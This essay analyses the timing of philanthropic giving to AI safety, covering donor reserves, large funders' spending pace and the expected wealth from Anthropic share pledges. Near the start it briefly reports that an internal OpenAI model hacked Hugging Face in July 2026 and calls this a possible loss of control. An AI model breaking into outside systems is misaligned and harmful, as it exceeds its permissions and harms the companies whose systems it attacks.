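Large funders have long discussed when to hold on to money, as Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, did in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2018). But they seem to have published little about how large a reserve for the period of fastest AI progress should be, or what event should prompt them to start spending it.

For a reserve to work, at least five things have to go right. The donor must recognise the moment, move the money quickly, find a recipient who is ready and have something worth funding, while markets and courts keep functioning. If each has an 80 percent chance and they are independent, the chance that all five happen is 33 percent. If the reserve earns 8 percent a year for three years, each dollar spent from it would then have to do about 2.4 times as much good as a dollar given today to match giving now. The five are probably linked,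 since a slow transition makes all of them easier, so the true chance may be higher.

Recognising when to spend the reserve may be the hardest step. In July 2026, an internal OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Zvi, in *AI #181*, called the episode "our clearest fire alarm yet". A donor who spent their whole reserve then would have had nothing left in November, when METR's estimate that AI was roughly doubling the speed of development at Anthropic seemed a better warning. Neither event showed when AGI would arrive. In Cook and Corlouer's model, by contrast, the funder learns exactly how much time is left when the warning comes.

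| Possible trigger | What outsiders can see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A serious incident, such as the Hugging Face attack | Most of the facts, after some weeks | It may show that a company lost control of a model without showing how close AGI is |
| A measured speed-up in AI research, such as METR's estimate | A headline number | The company can keep the best evidence secret |
| A company's announcement that AI does most of its research | What the company chooses to publish | The company can delay or exaggerate it |
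| A median forecast for AGI less than a year away | The forecast and its history | Forecasts can move by months within weeks |

A donor who plans to give when a particular event happens should write down beforehand what that event is, and set a date on which the money goes out even if it hasn't happened. Otherwise the donor can always decide that the latest warning sign is too uncertain and wait for the next one. The Patient Philanthropy Fund, which is still holding money for an exceptional opportunity, has no such date.

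A donor can usually sell an index fund or listed shares within days, but shares in a private AI company may be impossible to sell at short notice, and a lock-up can block sales for months after the company lists. The assets with the best chance of growing tenfold may therefore be the hardest to sell when the money is needed. An alarming incident could also lower the price of AI shares by making governments more likely to restrict the companies. Cash avoids these problems but gives up the high returns on which MacAskill's case relies.

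Existing organisations may not be able to absorb the money even if it arrives on time. An essay in the newsletter The Counterfactual argues that expanding fellowships such as MATS and research groups such as METR won't create enough capacity to use the money that AI company shareholders may give. New organisations would have to exist before the period of fastest progress, and someone would have to fund them while they are small. This again favours MacAskill's preparatory spending over holding a large reserve.

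Computing power is probably the quickest thing to buy. James Tillman explains in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026) why a single task may soon be able to use a great deal of it. Early reasoning models improved with more computing power per task, but only up to the most they had used on one task in training. Some recent models seem to keep improving well past that point. It might then make economic sense to use 100 or even 10,000 times as much computing power on an important problem as the model ever used on one during training. A donor with a reserve could pay for better answers this way without hiring anyone.

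Tillman thinks this works best where a model can easily check its progress, as in mathematics and hacking. Progress in much safety research is harder to check. He also expects AI companies to spend heavily on computing as they race towards particular goals. Donors would be bidding against them for the same chips, so the price of AI labour could rise during the months when donors are spending their reserves.

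Outsiders may also be unable to buy the most useful kind of work. Forethought's Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguishes alignment research from the direct work of making a particular AI system more aligned. Only a company with access to its own unreleased models can do much of the direct work. Ajeya Cotra, a former AI safety grantmaker at Coefficient Giving who now works at METR, discussed this period in an interview that The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast in April 2026 as *It's Crunch Time*. StationLM's outline of the interview lists OpenAI's strategy of using each generation of models to align the next, and a similar plan at Google DeepMind. If the companies follow these plans, most of the safety work done by AI in this period will happen inside them, at their own expense. Donors would be left to pay for outside work, such as checking the companies' claims, advising governments and explaining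 events to the public.

Staff for this outside work will be scarce, because few people understand AI well enough to advise a government in an emergency, and AI companies will want to hire them too. Public communication is easier to buy at short notice, since newspapers and websites sell advertising every day. But an advertisement from an unknown group is unlikely to persuade many people in a crisis, so the group needs to build its reputation beforehand.

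### What a donor with $50,000 could do

The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to individuals and small groups. *A qualitative case for LTFF*, an essay on the fund's role, estimates that $1 million pays for roughly ten person-years of work. At that rate, $50,000 pays one person for six months. If the donor invests the $50,000 at 8 percent a year for four years, it becomes $68,000 and pays for about eight months at today's prices. If it grows tenfold, it pays for five years.

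The donor could buy AI labour instead. An agent cost $4 an hour in Anthropic's study. At that rate, $50,000 pays for 12,500 hours, enough for about 50 projects of the study's size, not counting the cost of chips. Someone still has to choose the problems and check the answers. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) predicted that people who are very good at directing AI systems would become about ten times as productive and suggested that philanthropists support them, though it acknowledged that there is no simple way to measure this skill.

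A small donor who gives now can start learning whom to fund when AI progress is fastest, while one who waits until then would have to choose strangers in a hurry. For example, the donor could pay one promising person for three months, see what that person produces with AI tools, and decide whether to continue. *We need unhobbled donors*, a post on LessWrong, argues that small donors with different views are well placed to start a range of approaches, because a large funder can concentrate its money on a single worldview.

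A small reserve can make sense if a donor knows a particular group well and that group can't raise emergency money elsewhere. The donor and the group could agree in advance on what the money is for and what would trigger its release. The group may be able to hold the reserve itself, which would avoid delay and the risk that the donor changes their mind.

For most working donors, a future salary already serves as a reserve. Donors whose jobs disappear as AI improves are an exception, because their income may stop just as the period of fastest progress begins. They have good reason to save for their own living costs.

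## How the spending of large funders affects when small donors should give

Large funders can crowd out a small gift, so a small donor deciding which year to give needs to know how much large funders give and whether they spread it sensibly over time.

### How much the large funders give

A LessWrong post estimates that philanthropists will give about $1.6 billion to AI safety nonprofits in 2026, about $1.2 billion of it from Coefficient Giving. The Coefficient Giving figure looks right, because its own forecast of more than $1 billion covers technical safety, security and training but apparently leaves out policy work.

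The other $400 million is harder to confirm. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, planned to give $20–40 million in 2026. Of that, $6–12 million is for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, leaving $14–28 million for everything else. The fund gave about $29 million to AI work in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), so its AI giving has probably fallen unless it exceeded its plan. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, a private fund for major donors, paid out $11.1 million in its first nine months. Longview's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* reports a total of more than $50 million for 2025, including work on nuclear weapons.

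The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, expects to spend at least $1 billion over a year, but that includes spending on curing diseases, jobs and community programmes as well as "AI resilience". The estimate of $400 million is therefore right only if the foundation's resilience grants and private donors supply most of that sum.

The same writer puts recent growth at 1.6-fold a year, which would imply a total of $1 billion in 2025. The 2025 figures for Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview add up to about $430 million. Policy grants and private donors may account for part of the difference, but growth has probably been faster than 1.6-fold. Coefficient Giving also commits money faster than organisations spend it. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood Research, and $68 million over three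 years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

### Spending as a share of wealth

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* implies that Moskovitz had about $10 billion in March 2026. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient Giving is on track to give $2 billion this year across all its causes. That is about a fifth of Moskovitz's wealth, and the AI grants alone are about a tenth. Cook and Corlouer's 2022 estimate for the whole field was 3 percent or less.

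These shares are rough. Other donors supplied more than $200 million of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. An Associated Press story on KSL reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit, so his personal wealth probably leaves out money they still intend to give. On the other hand, $2 billion may be too low. The Next Web (2026) reports that roughly half of it is a one-off $1 billion for global health. Adding the AI commitments and more than $150 million for biosecurity to that $1 billion already brings the total above $2 billion.

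At $2 billion a year and an 8 percent return, $10 billion would last a little over six years. Tuna told Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that the couple are approaching a "spend-down rate", one that uses up the fortune. Spending $2 billion a year is about right for a funder who accepts the Metaculus median, since the spending formula then gives 18 percent a year at η = 1.

Other large funders are spending their money much more slowly. The OpenAI Foundation's shares were worth about $220 billion at OpenAI's March valuation, so $1 billion is less than half a percent of their value. The essay *$1 billion is not enough* argues that a charity expecting superintelligence soon should plan to spend everything quickly. The LessWrong writer expects more than $100 billion to become available for AI safety, much of it from AI company shares, and this year's $1.6 billion is less than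 2 percent of that.

The writer also calculates that funding every AI safety nonprofit until superintelligence would cost only about $7 billion in today's money, and concludes that donors are giving too little now. The calculation assumes that spending starts at $1.5 billion and grows 1.6-fold a year while investments double every year. If investments grew 1.7-fold a year instead, the cost would be about $25 billion.

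### When the date of a small gift doesn't matter

Suppose a large funder divides its spending across years as well as it can, so that the last dollar spent each year does the same good, after accounting for investment returns and the risk that later money comes too late. A small donor with the same aims, forecasts and returns would then gain nothing by giving in one year rather than another.

A dollar saved at 8 percent becomes $1.08 after a year. The Metaculus median implies an 84 percent chance that AGI will not have arrived by then, so saving a dollar provides an average of $0.91 to spend before AGI. A funder who has spread its spending well over time will therefore have planned for the last dollar it spends next year to do 10 percent more good than the last dollar it spends this year.

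| Good done by next year's last dollar, relative to this year's | Value of waiting a year, relative to giving now | Large funder's pace | Small donor should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.73 | Too slow | Give now |
| 1.1 | 1.00 | Right | Choose either |
| 1.4 | 1.27 | Too fast | Wait |

Even when a large funder is spending at the right pace, a small donor who might not follow through on giving later should give now, and one who expects a higher return than the funder should wait.

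In an online discussion, one participant objected to the view that gifts do more good now. Anyone who expects the value of Coefficient Giving's grants to fall, the participant argued, is implying that it is making a mistake by not spending more money sooner. Another participant replied that it might not have enough grantmakers to do so. The first answered that a good funder would also spend the right amount on hiring. This is correct, but funders do make mistakes, and small donors can take advantage of them.

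### Funders who disagree about the future

Large funders and small donors may also have different forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Trammell modelled two funders who support the same cause, watch each other's spending and differ only in patience. A funder who expects AGI early is like the less patient funder, because both prefer to spend sooner.

Suppose each funder has $1 billion and η is 1. The impatient funder accepts the Metaculus median and has a total discount rate of 18 percent a year. The patient funder accepts the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 and has a rate of 4 percent. Alone, the impatient funder would start by giving $180 million a year. In Trammell's model, it starts at $267 million because it knows the patient funder will pay later. The patient funder gives nothing until the impatient funder runs out of money after about six years. It then gives 4 percent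 of its fund a year, and total spending falls by more than half.

If the patient funder gave 4 percent from the beginning, it would add $40 million in the first year, but the impatient funder would cut its own giving from $267 million to $240 million. About two thirds of the early gift would replace money the cause would have received anyway. Trammell shows that as a patient funder's share of the total shrinks towards zero, having to give early is almost as bad for it as losing the whole fund.

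That result depends on money keeping its value when it is given later. If the impatient funder had $10 billion and the patient donor $20,000, the donor's best plan under the same equations would be to wait 77 years. Few people can carry out such a plan, and AGI would probably arrive first even on the panel's median forecast. The model also leaves out new donors, who could increase the cause's funding while the patient donor waits.

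If a small donor and the large funder have the same forecast of when AGI will arrive, the date of the small donor's gift doesn't matter. Donors who expect AGI sooner than the large funder does should give first, although the large funder can respond by giving less now and more later.

Trammell also considers an impatient funder that can't spend above a certain rate. It gives at that limit whatever the patient funder does, so early gifts add to the total instead of replacing its money. Coefficient Giving may be close to this case, since it says staff time is its main constraint. If a small donor pays for a project in its queue, a grantmaker can move on to the next one.

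### Do large funders spread their money well?

Coefficient Giving now thinks it probably gave too slowly for several years. It argues that money is worth more to organisations today than in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. One commenter on the essay about the OpenAI Foundation claimed that the pace was slow mainly because Moskovitz didn't want to spend faster. Tuna gives a different example from global health, where her team identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but acted slowly, partly because it decided to wait for more data.

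The pace of Coefficient Giving's AI spending has been hard to predict. In March 2026 its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating organisations that could use more money in 2027 and 2028. By autumn, AI commitments were forecast to nearly triple. A donor who had relied on Berger's warning would have expected far less competition.

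Coefficient Giving has sped up its grantmaking, partly because a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It also made its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

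Large funders could speed up their spending too much. Shorter investigations may lead to more bad grants, and Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If the main shortage is of people, some of this year's money may only raise salaries, and a donor could do better by waiting until more researchers have finished training. There is little evidence that funders are speeding up too much, though, and a shortage of people also strengthens the case for funding training now.

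Coefficient Giving has also moved away from the principle behind the equal-value argument. Berger wrote that it has historically tried to make the last dollar do the same good in each cause, but now needs to pay more attention to ambitious goals. Many of its best grants were far above its funding bar and required staff to find a founder or help create the organisation first. This may be a better way to run a large foundation, but it gives small donors less reason to assume that the last dollar does equal good everywhere.

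Good organisations can still be short of money. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, someone who sometimes recommends grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund named five groups, including METR and MATS, that could each use another $10 million. The commenter asked why Coefficient Giving needed more grantmakers when the fund's temporary advisers could move millions after a month or two of work. A team leader at Coefficient Giving gave several possible reasons why such groups have gaps:

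- The group wants money from other funders, which is scarcer than Coefficient Giving's.
- More money would do some good, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar.
- The group has only recently become able to use more, and staff can't reassess every group every few months.
- The group is waiting for a review.

The last two reasons favour giving now, because a grantmaker may later close the gap. A group that wants independent money will probably still want it next year, so timing matters less. If a project falls below the bar, Coefficient Giving's pace matters little, and the donor should first ask whether the bar is wrong.

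Some organisations may never get Coefficient Giving's money. PauseAI US campaigns for a pause in AI development, and its director, Holly Elmore, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Whatever the reason, a donor to such a group can ignore Coefficient Giving's schedule and apply the break-even rule to the group's own prospects. Berger expects Coefficient Giving to be more tempted to avoid risk as it works with more donors, so more groups may end up in this position.

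### An example with $20,000

An organisation wants to hire a researcher for ten weeks this year, which would cost about $20,000 at the rate of $100,000 per person-year used earlier. A large funder will cover the organisation's whole budget next year but can't review it before then. A donor has $20,000 and can give it now or invest it for a year at 8 percent.

Each dollar that fills the gap counts as one unit of good. If the large funder would have filled the gap anyway, the donor's gift frees the funder's money for its next-best project, which does half as much good per dollar. The donor sees a 30 percent chance that someone else will fill the gap this year, in which case the gift would also do half as much good. Giving $20,000 now therefore does 20,000 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 17,000 units of good.

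If the donor waits, the money grows to $21,600. With an 84 percent chance that it arrives in time and a 95 percent chance that the donor follows through, the expected gift is about $17,200. But by then the large funder is paying for the organisation, so the gift does only about 8,600 units of good. Waiting would do more good than giving now only if the investment returned more than 113 percent in the year.

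| Situation | Giving now | Waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Large funder fills the gap next year, and the donor finds nothing better | 17,000 | 8,600 |
| Large funder fills the gap next year, but the donor finds another gap just as good | 17,000 | 17,200 |
| Large funder pays this year and leaves a gap next year | 10,000 | 17,200 |

The second row is almost a tie, so a donor who regularly finds neglected projects loses little by waiting a year. The third row could apply when a multi-year grant ends and the funder doesn't renew it.

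The donor can refine the 30 percent figure by asking the organisation where it has applied, when it expects answers and what it will do without the gift. Other funders may be quicker than the large one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months to complete a full round, but it also awards speculation grants continuously, and most organisations that win one get the money within a month. The fund also pledges to match outside donations to some organisations, so a small gift may bring in more money if it comes before the pledge runs out.

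Some funding gaps have a deadline. Founders Pledge describes nonprofits that are helping the EU's AI Office enforce safety rules and need money before an enforcement deadline, and lists a $500,000 grant to a team at the research group FAR.AI. A gift made after such a deadline could be useless even if AGI is decades away.

Donors without time to look for funding gaps now have fewer places to give. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, which had granted more than $3.5 million from over 2,000 donors, is closing so that Longview can concentrate on advising major donors. Longview directs small donors to a Giving What We Can fund that covers the same risks. Giving through a fund saves donors time, but their money may go unspent for a while if the fund is also short of staff to assess projects.

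## The money coming from AI company shares and the case for giving before it

A dollar given later buys less if a lot of new money reaches the field first. Most of the new money that AI safety donors expect is in shares of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), a Fortune article, reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November.

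### What Anthropic, its staff and its founders have promised

Anthropic created the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund in October and gave it 846.8 million shares, 5 percent of the company at the end of June. At the listing price, they are worth about $70 billion. Anthropic wholly owns the fund and has not yet explained how it will choose recipients or when it will pay them. The board may add another 2 percent of the company each time its value rises 50 percent above a baseline. The news site TechCrunch puts that baseline at $83 a share, so the next addition would come near $124.50. The fund would then be worth about twice as much as at the listing.

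Employees are another source of money. About half of Anthropic's 5,300 staff pledge shares to charity through a company programme. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that employees have pledged about $23 billion, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares, at a share price of $95. If those are the only two rates, roughly two thirds of the pledged value earns the higher match. Staff who pledge also get extra votes on certain special matters, almost in proportion to what they pledge, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share prospectus. The match and the extra votes reward staff for pledging but give them no reason to pay the money out quickly.

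Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. In March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer estimated that the same pledges were worth $37.8 billion. The pledges are not legally binding, and Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its prospectus. The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

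Lock-ups prevent the sale of most of these shares until 2027. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35 percent after the company's first results. After that, most of them must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must wait 60 days after making a plan before they sell. For most holders, the lock-up ends when Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results, or after 180 days, on 17 May 2027, at the latest. The founders must keep most of their shares for up to a year, though they may transfer up to 29 percent after 180 days. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists 23 release dates from the prospectus, the last of them in November 2027.

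| Channel | Value at $83 a share | When large sums can first move | What could reduce or delay them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No date announced | Anthropic decides what the fund supports |
| Employee pledges and match | $66 billion | Spring 2027 | Donor-advised funds have no yearly payout requirement |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Up to 29 percent by May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | The founders can withdraw them |

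Together these come to about $248 billion, or 17 percent of the company. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 20 percent, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

The OpenAI Foundation already owns its roughly $220 billion of OpenAI shares, so it needs no pledge. Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that the value of leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, according to the Associated Press story on KSL. That yearly amount is about 8 percent of the Anthropic promises and the foundation's shares combined, and about 6 percent of the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025. The estimate includes giving to every cause, and the Associated Press calls it "napkin math".

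### How much may reach AI safety

Before the listing, the LessWrong writer who put this year's AI safety giving at $1.6 billion guessed how much of Anthropic would end up funding good AI safety work. The writer multiplied each shareholder group's stake by the fraction of it they expected the group to donate to such work.

| Holders | Share of Anthropic | Part that goes to good AI safety work | Value at $1.5 trillion |
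|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10% | 17% | $26 billion |
| Staff | 25% | 14% | $53 billion |
| Outside investors | 65% | 3.5% | $34 billion |

The writer trimmed the total to 7 percent of the company, or about $105 billion, and warned readers not to rely on that figure. The staff figure looks too high because it rests on a guess that they have pledged 65 percent of their shares, or about 16 percent of the company. TechCrunch's later estimate comes to between 4 and 5 percent, even including the match. With that estimate and the same proportion of pledged money going to good safety work, a little over a fifth, the staff contribution falls from $53 billion to $14 billion and the total to about $74 billion.

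The investors' figure is also doubtful. It implies that investors who fund AI safety own about $49 billion of Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors, but the size of the stake they moved into a nonprofit isn't public.

Earlier guesses were too low. In December 2025, a participant in a LessWrong discussion used made-up numbers that implied employees would donate $7.5 billion over twenty years. Another thought that was far too high and guessed $250 million to $1 billion in total. TechCrunch estimates that employees have since pledged about $23 billion, although hardly any of it has reached a working charity.

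The match also covers only gifts to the kind of charity that can do little lobbying and can't support candidates. If a longer-serving employee pledges one share to such a charity, the charity gets four, whereas a lobbying group would get only one. Ignoring tax, the lobbying group would have to do four times as much good per dollar for that employee to prefer it, or twice as much for newer staff. A donor who doesn't work at Anthropic loses no match by giving to a lobbying group.

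Anthropic also funds some policy work directly. This year it has given $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that advocates AI safeguards. That is small compared with Coefficient Giving's commitments for the year, but large for an advocacy group.

### Kaufman's case for giving first

The best-known argument for giving ahead of this money is *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman, 2025), which came out in December 2025, a year before the listing. Kaufman was thinking of drawing on savings to give sooner, as his family then did. Many Anthropic staff share his outlook on charity, and he expected them to have a great deal of money soon. The groups he most wanted to support might then be unable to use more money, so he thought a dollar would do more good before the money came.

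In his example, other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000 to give. If he gives it all now, the charity has $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If he splits it evenly, the charity has $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. Moving $100,000 from next year to this year therefore raises this year's funding by 9 percent and lowers next year's by only 1 percent.

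At η = 1, equal percentage increases do equal good. The $100,000 would then have to grow to about $909,000 within a year to do as much good as it would now. At η = 0.5, it would still have to triple.

Kaufman told a commenter that he was thinking more about smooth growth than diminishing returns. He leads a biosecurity project and had found that programmes take time to grow. Suppose the charity can at most triple its budget in a year, because it has to hire and train people. With $1.1 million this year it can use $3.3 million next year, and with $1.2 million it can use $3.6 million. The extra $100,000 lets it use $300,000 that others are already offering but that it otherwise could not use. The tripling limit is invented, and the gain appears only if the charity spends the early gift on growing rather than keeping it in reserve.

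Kaufman also regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, before Coefficient Giving started funding it.

### What has happened since

Kaufman assumed a valuation of $300 billion, the figure in a funding round then under way, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He took the listing date from a prediction market whose median was June 2027. Anthropic listed seven months before that date, at five times the valuation he had assumed. Dickens, whose models of giving appeared earlier, had thought a listing much less likely, guessing in a comment that there was a 30 percent chance of one by the end of 2028 and a 50 percent chance that Anthropic would never list.

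Kaufman meant the tenfold rise in his example as an illustration, but Vasco Grilo, another commenter, tested it as a forecast. Funding for causes linked to effective altruism was about $900 million a year, so a tenfold rise would mean $9 billion in 2026, or 3 percent of Anthropic's assumed value. At the listing valuation, $9 billion is 0.6 percent of the company, so the amount looks more plausible now than it did then.

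The money didn't arrive in 2026, though. In February, Anthropic let staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. Someone with partly private information wrote on LessWrong that only about $250 million of the proceeds went to donor-advised funds, because the sale's rules capped the amount. Employees' contracts also reportedly forbid them to borrow against their shares, which would otherwise be the obvious way to give before the lock-ups end.

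Even so, AI safety funding rose steeply because Coefficient Giving nearly tripled its commitments. Berger said in July that it might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to the expected wealth. So a donor who followed Kaufman's advice in December 2025 gave before a large increase, although little of it came from Anthropic's staff.

This fits an objection from Grilo, who thought that large funders should already have spread their spending so that the last dollar does as much good in one year as in another. He accepted that they might have misjudged how much Anthropic's staff would give, but would have been surprised if they were badly wrong. Coefficient Giving did move spending earlier, so part of the advantage of giving early is already gone. The rest remains because Coefficient Giving is short of staff to review grants and because nobody can yet spend most of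 the Anthropic money.

Charities also don't count on the money, which helps keep the gap open. A charity that was sure of receiving millions next year could spend down its reserves and hire today. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. That caution is sensible after the sudden loss of FTX's money in 2022, but it means someone else has to fund growth before the money comes.

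### How much a saved dollar would have to grow

Suppose a donor today uses the break-even rule to decide whether to wait two years, until late 2028. The Metaculus median implies a 71 percent chance that AGI won't have arrived by then. If the donor has a 95 percent chance of sticking to the plan each year, the chance of sticking to it for both years, k, is about 90 percent. The table shows the factor by which the saved money must grow for waiting to match giving now.

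| AI safety giving in 2028 | η = 0.5 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.6 billion, as in 2026 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| $3.2 billion | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| $9 billion | 3.7 | 8.8 |

The last row is the total if a fifth of Ransohoff's $37 billion a year went to AI safety on top of this year's giving. That is probably too high, since it applies a guess about Anthropic's donors to the whole industry. Over two years, a stock index returning 8 percent a year would multiply the money by about 1.2, and a portfolio returning 60 percent a year would multiply it by about 2.6. Even at 60 percent, waiting is better only if giving stays flat, or if it doubles and the returns to giving diminish slowly.

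The table assumes that the field can use no more money in 2028 than it can now. If the field's capacity grows by 30 percent a year, it will be able to use about 1.7 times as much in 2028, and the highest figure falls from 8.8 to about 5.2. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving who wrote about the coming money thought it plausible that doubling the funding would make the next opportunity half as good, which corresponds to the η = 1 column.

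### Pledges, prices and delays

Several commenters thought much of the money would never come. Nick Laing welcomed Kaufman's optimism but expected moderate to heavy disappointment, because people who become rich tend to find reasons to keep what they once meant to give. The philosopher Leif Wenar, though a severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he trusts Anthropic's employees to mostly honour their pledges. Past donors' records help somewhat in judging who is right, but Kaufman's argument doesn't depend on the founders' money.

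If the founders give nothing and the Public Benefit Fund gives nothing to AI safety, that leaves $66 billion in employee pledges and matches. If a fifth of that goes to AI safety and the donors pay out a tenth of that share each year, the field receives about $1.3 billion a year, close to the $3.2 billion row of the table. The estimate depends mostly on the payout rate, and there is no evidence yet of what that will be.

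The share price matters because Anthropic and its staff will give shares, not cash. Each dollar on the price adds about $1.6 billion to the combined value of the fund, the employee pledges and the match, which is as much as all philanthropic giving to AI safety this year. Prices may well fall. In Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*, the strategist Neil Wilson notes that eight of the ten largest US listings of the year were below their offer price on 18 November, with an average return of minus 23.1 percent. The same percentage fall from $83 would cut the combined value from $136 billion to about $105 billion.

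Insiders selling their shares could push the price down further. In the version of the prospectus that Financial Express read, holders could sell up to 1.6 billion shares in the first 76 days, almost twice the number then planned for the listing. The charitable shares add to the supply, since the fund, the pledges and the match come to about 1.65 billion shares and most charities will want to sell theirs.

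The price would have to fall about 80 percent to return Anthropic to the valuation Kaufman assumed. The company is also in a stronger position than it was then. Dickens had warned that young, unprofitable, fast-growing companies often fail. By Zvi's account, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still held $131 billion. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter but reports a profit excluding share-based pay and charitable contributions. Kaufman told Transformer that, unlike FTX's grants, donations from legitimately earned shares wouldn't face demands for repayment, even if the whole industry collapsed.

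A crash would help donors who had saved cash, because AGI would probably be further away and other donors would be poorer. Suppose AI safety giving fell to $1.2 billion after a crash, the chance that AGI had not arrived by late 2028 rose to 85 percent, η is 1, and cash earns 4 percent a year. A saved dollar would then do about 1.1 times as much good as a dollar given now. If there were no crash and giving reached $9 billion, a saved dollar would do about 0.12 times as much good. On average, waiting does more good only if the chance of a crash within two years is about 90 percent or more. One commenter on Kaufman's post, Yarrow Bouchard, put the chance that AI is in a bubble at about 95 percent, but had no idea when it would burst.

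The money may also come slowly. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly or not at all early on, because they are busy and choosing takes time. Others expect AI donors to be quicker. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, which provides donor-advised funds to Anthropic staff, says people who work in AI are already giving. The historian Benjamin Soskis thinks their sense of AI's extreme danger and promise should make them give more urgently than earlier generations of rich donors, although he finds that few technology executives have managed to give away their whole fortunes.

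If the money arrives slowly, a donor can wait longer before their donation loses value. Someone who needs until the spring to investigate a project loses little, since the largest sums can't arrive before then. Waiting until 2029 is riskier, because by then the founders and most staff will have been free to sell their shares for more than a year.

Donors who believe the shortest forecasts have a different reason to give now. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, much of the Anthropic money will reach charities during or after the events it was meant to influence. A dollar saved until 2028 would compete with little other money, but it would probably also come too late. Giving now is therefore better whether AGI comes before the Anthropic money or a few years after it.

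### Money that goes to other causes

New money lowers the value of an AI safety donation only if that money also goes to AI safety. Anthropic has said its fund might make large gifts to traditional nonprofits and payments to particular groups of people, and gave AI's effect on jobs as an example. The company has already committed $200 million to study and address that effect, $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million to charities in the San Francisco area. At least one founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a US savings programme for children, according to the US Treasury secretary. Global health and animal welfare groups also hope to receive some of the money.

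The money will probably be spread unevenly within AI safety. Transformer expects groups that evaluate models, do alignment research or design practical rules to do well, because their work fits Anthropic's plans. It thinks PauseAI, Evitable and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups, are unlikely to get much. One LessWrong writer expects most donations from Anthropic shareholders to pay for inoffensive research of the kind AI companies already do.

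Another writer disagreed, pointing out that Anthropic's leaders have publicly supported giving the world an option to slow or pause AI development. The company says it will research the systems needed to verify that others have stopped. However, Zvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Its staff might therefore pay for research on verifying a pause and leave campaigns against AI companies to others.

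Some groups will turn this money down. METR refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and it told Transformer that in practice it is usually stricter. Its independence is especially valuable now that some of its staff have worked inside Anthropic. Under Anthropic's safety policy, outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky, who works there and led the drafting of the policy, has noted that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for such reviewers. Epoch AI does accept money from large AI companies.

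Groups that take money from AI company shares may lose public trust. A reader quoted by Transformer warned that critics could easily portray them as a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders. An evaluator with two years of independent funding saved can turn down a gift that would compromise it, so donors with no ties to AI companies help it more than their share of its budget suggests.

Other gaps come from the limits of existing funders. Todd noted in January 2025 that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, had stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and many groups outside the United States that didn't want to seem influenced by an American funder. As a private foundation, Good Ventures can't support political campaigns and can fund very little lobbying. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the projects it recommends to other AI safety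 donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar it gives from Good Ventures, because it is badly placed to fund those projects itself.

### Which gifts to make before the money arrives

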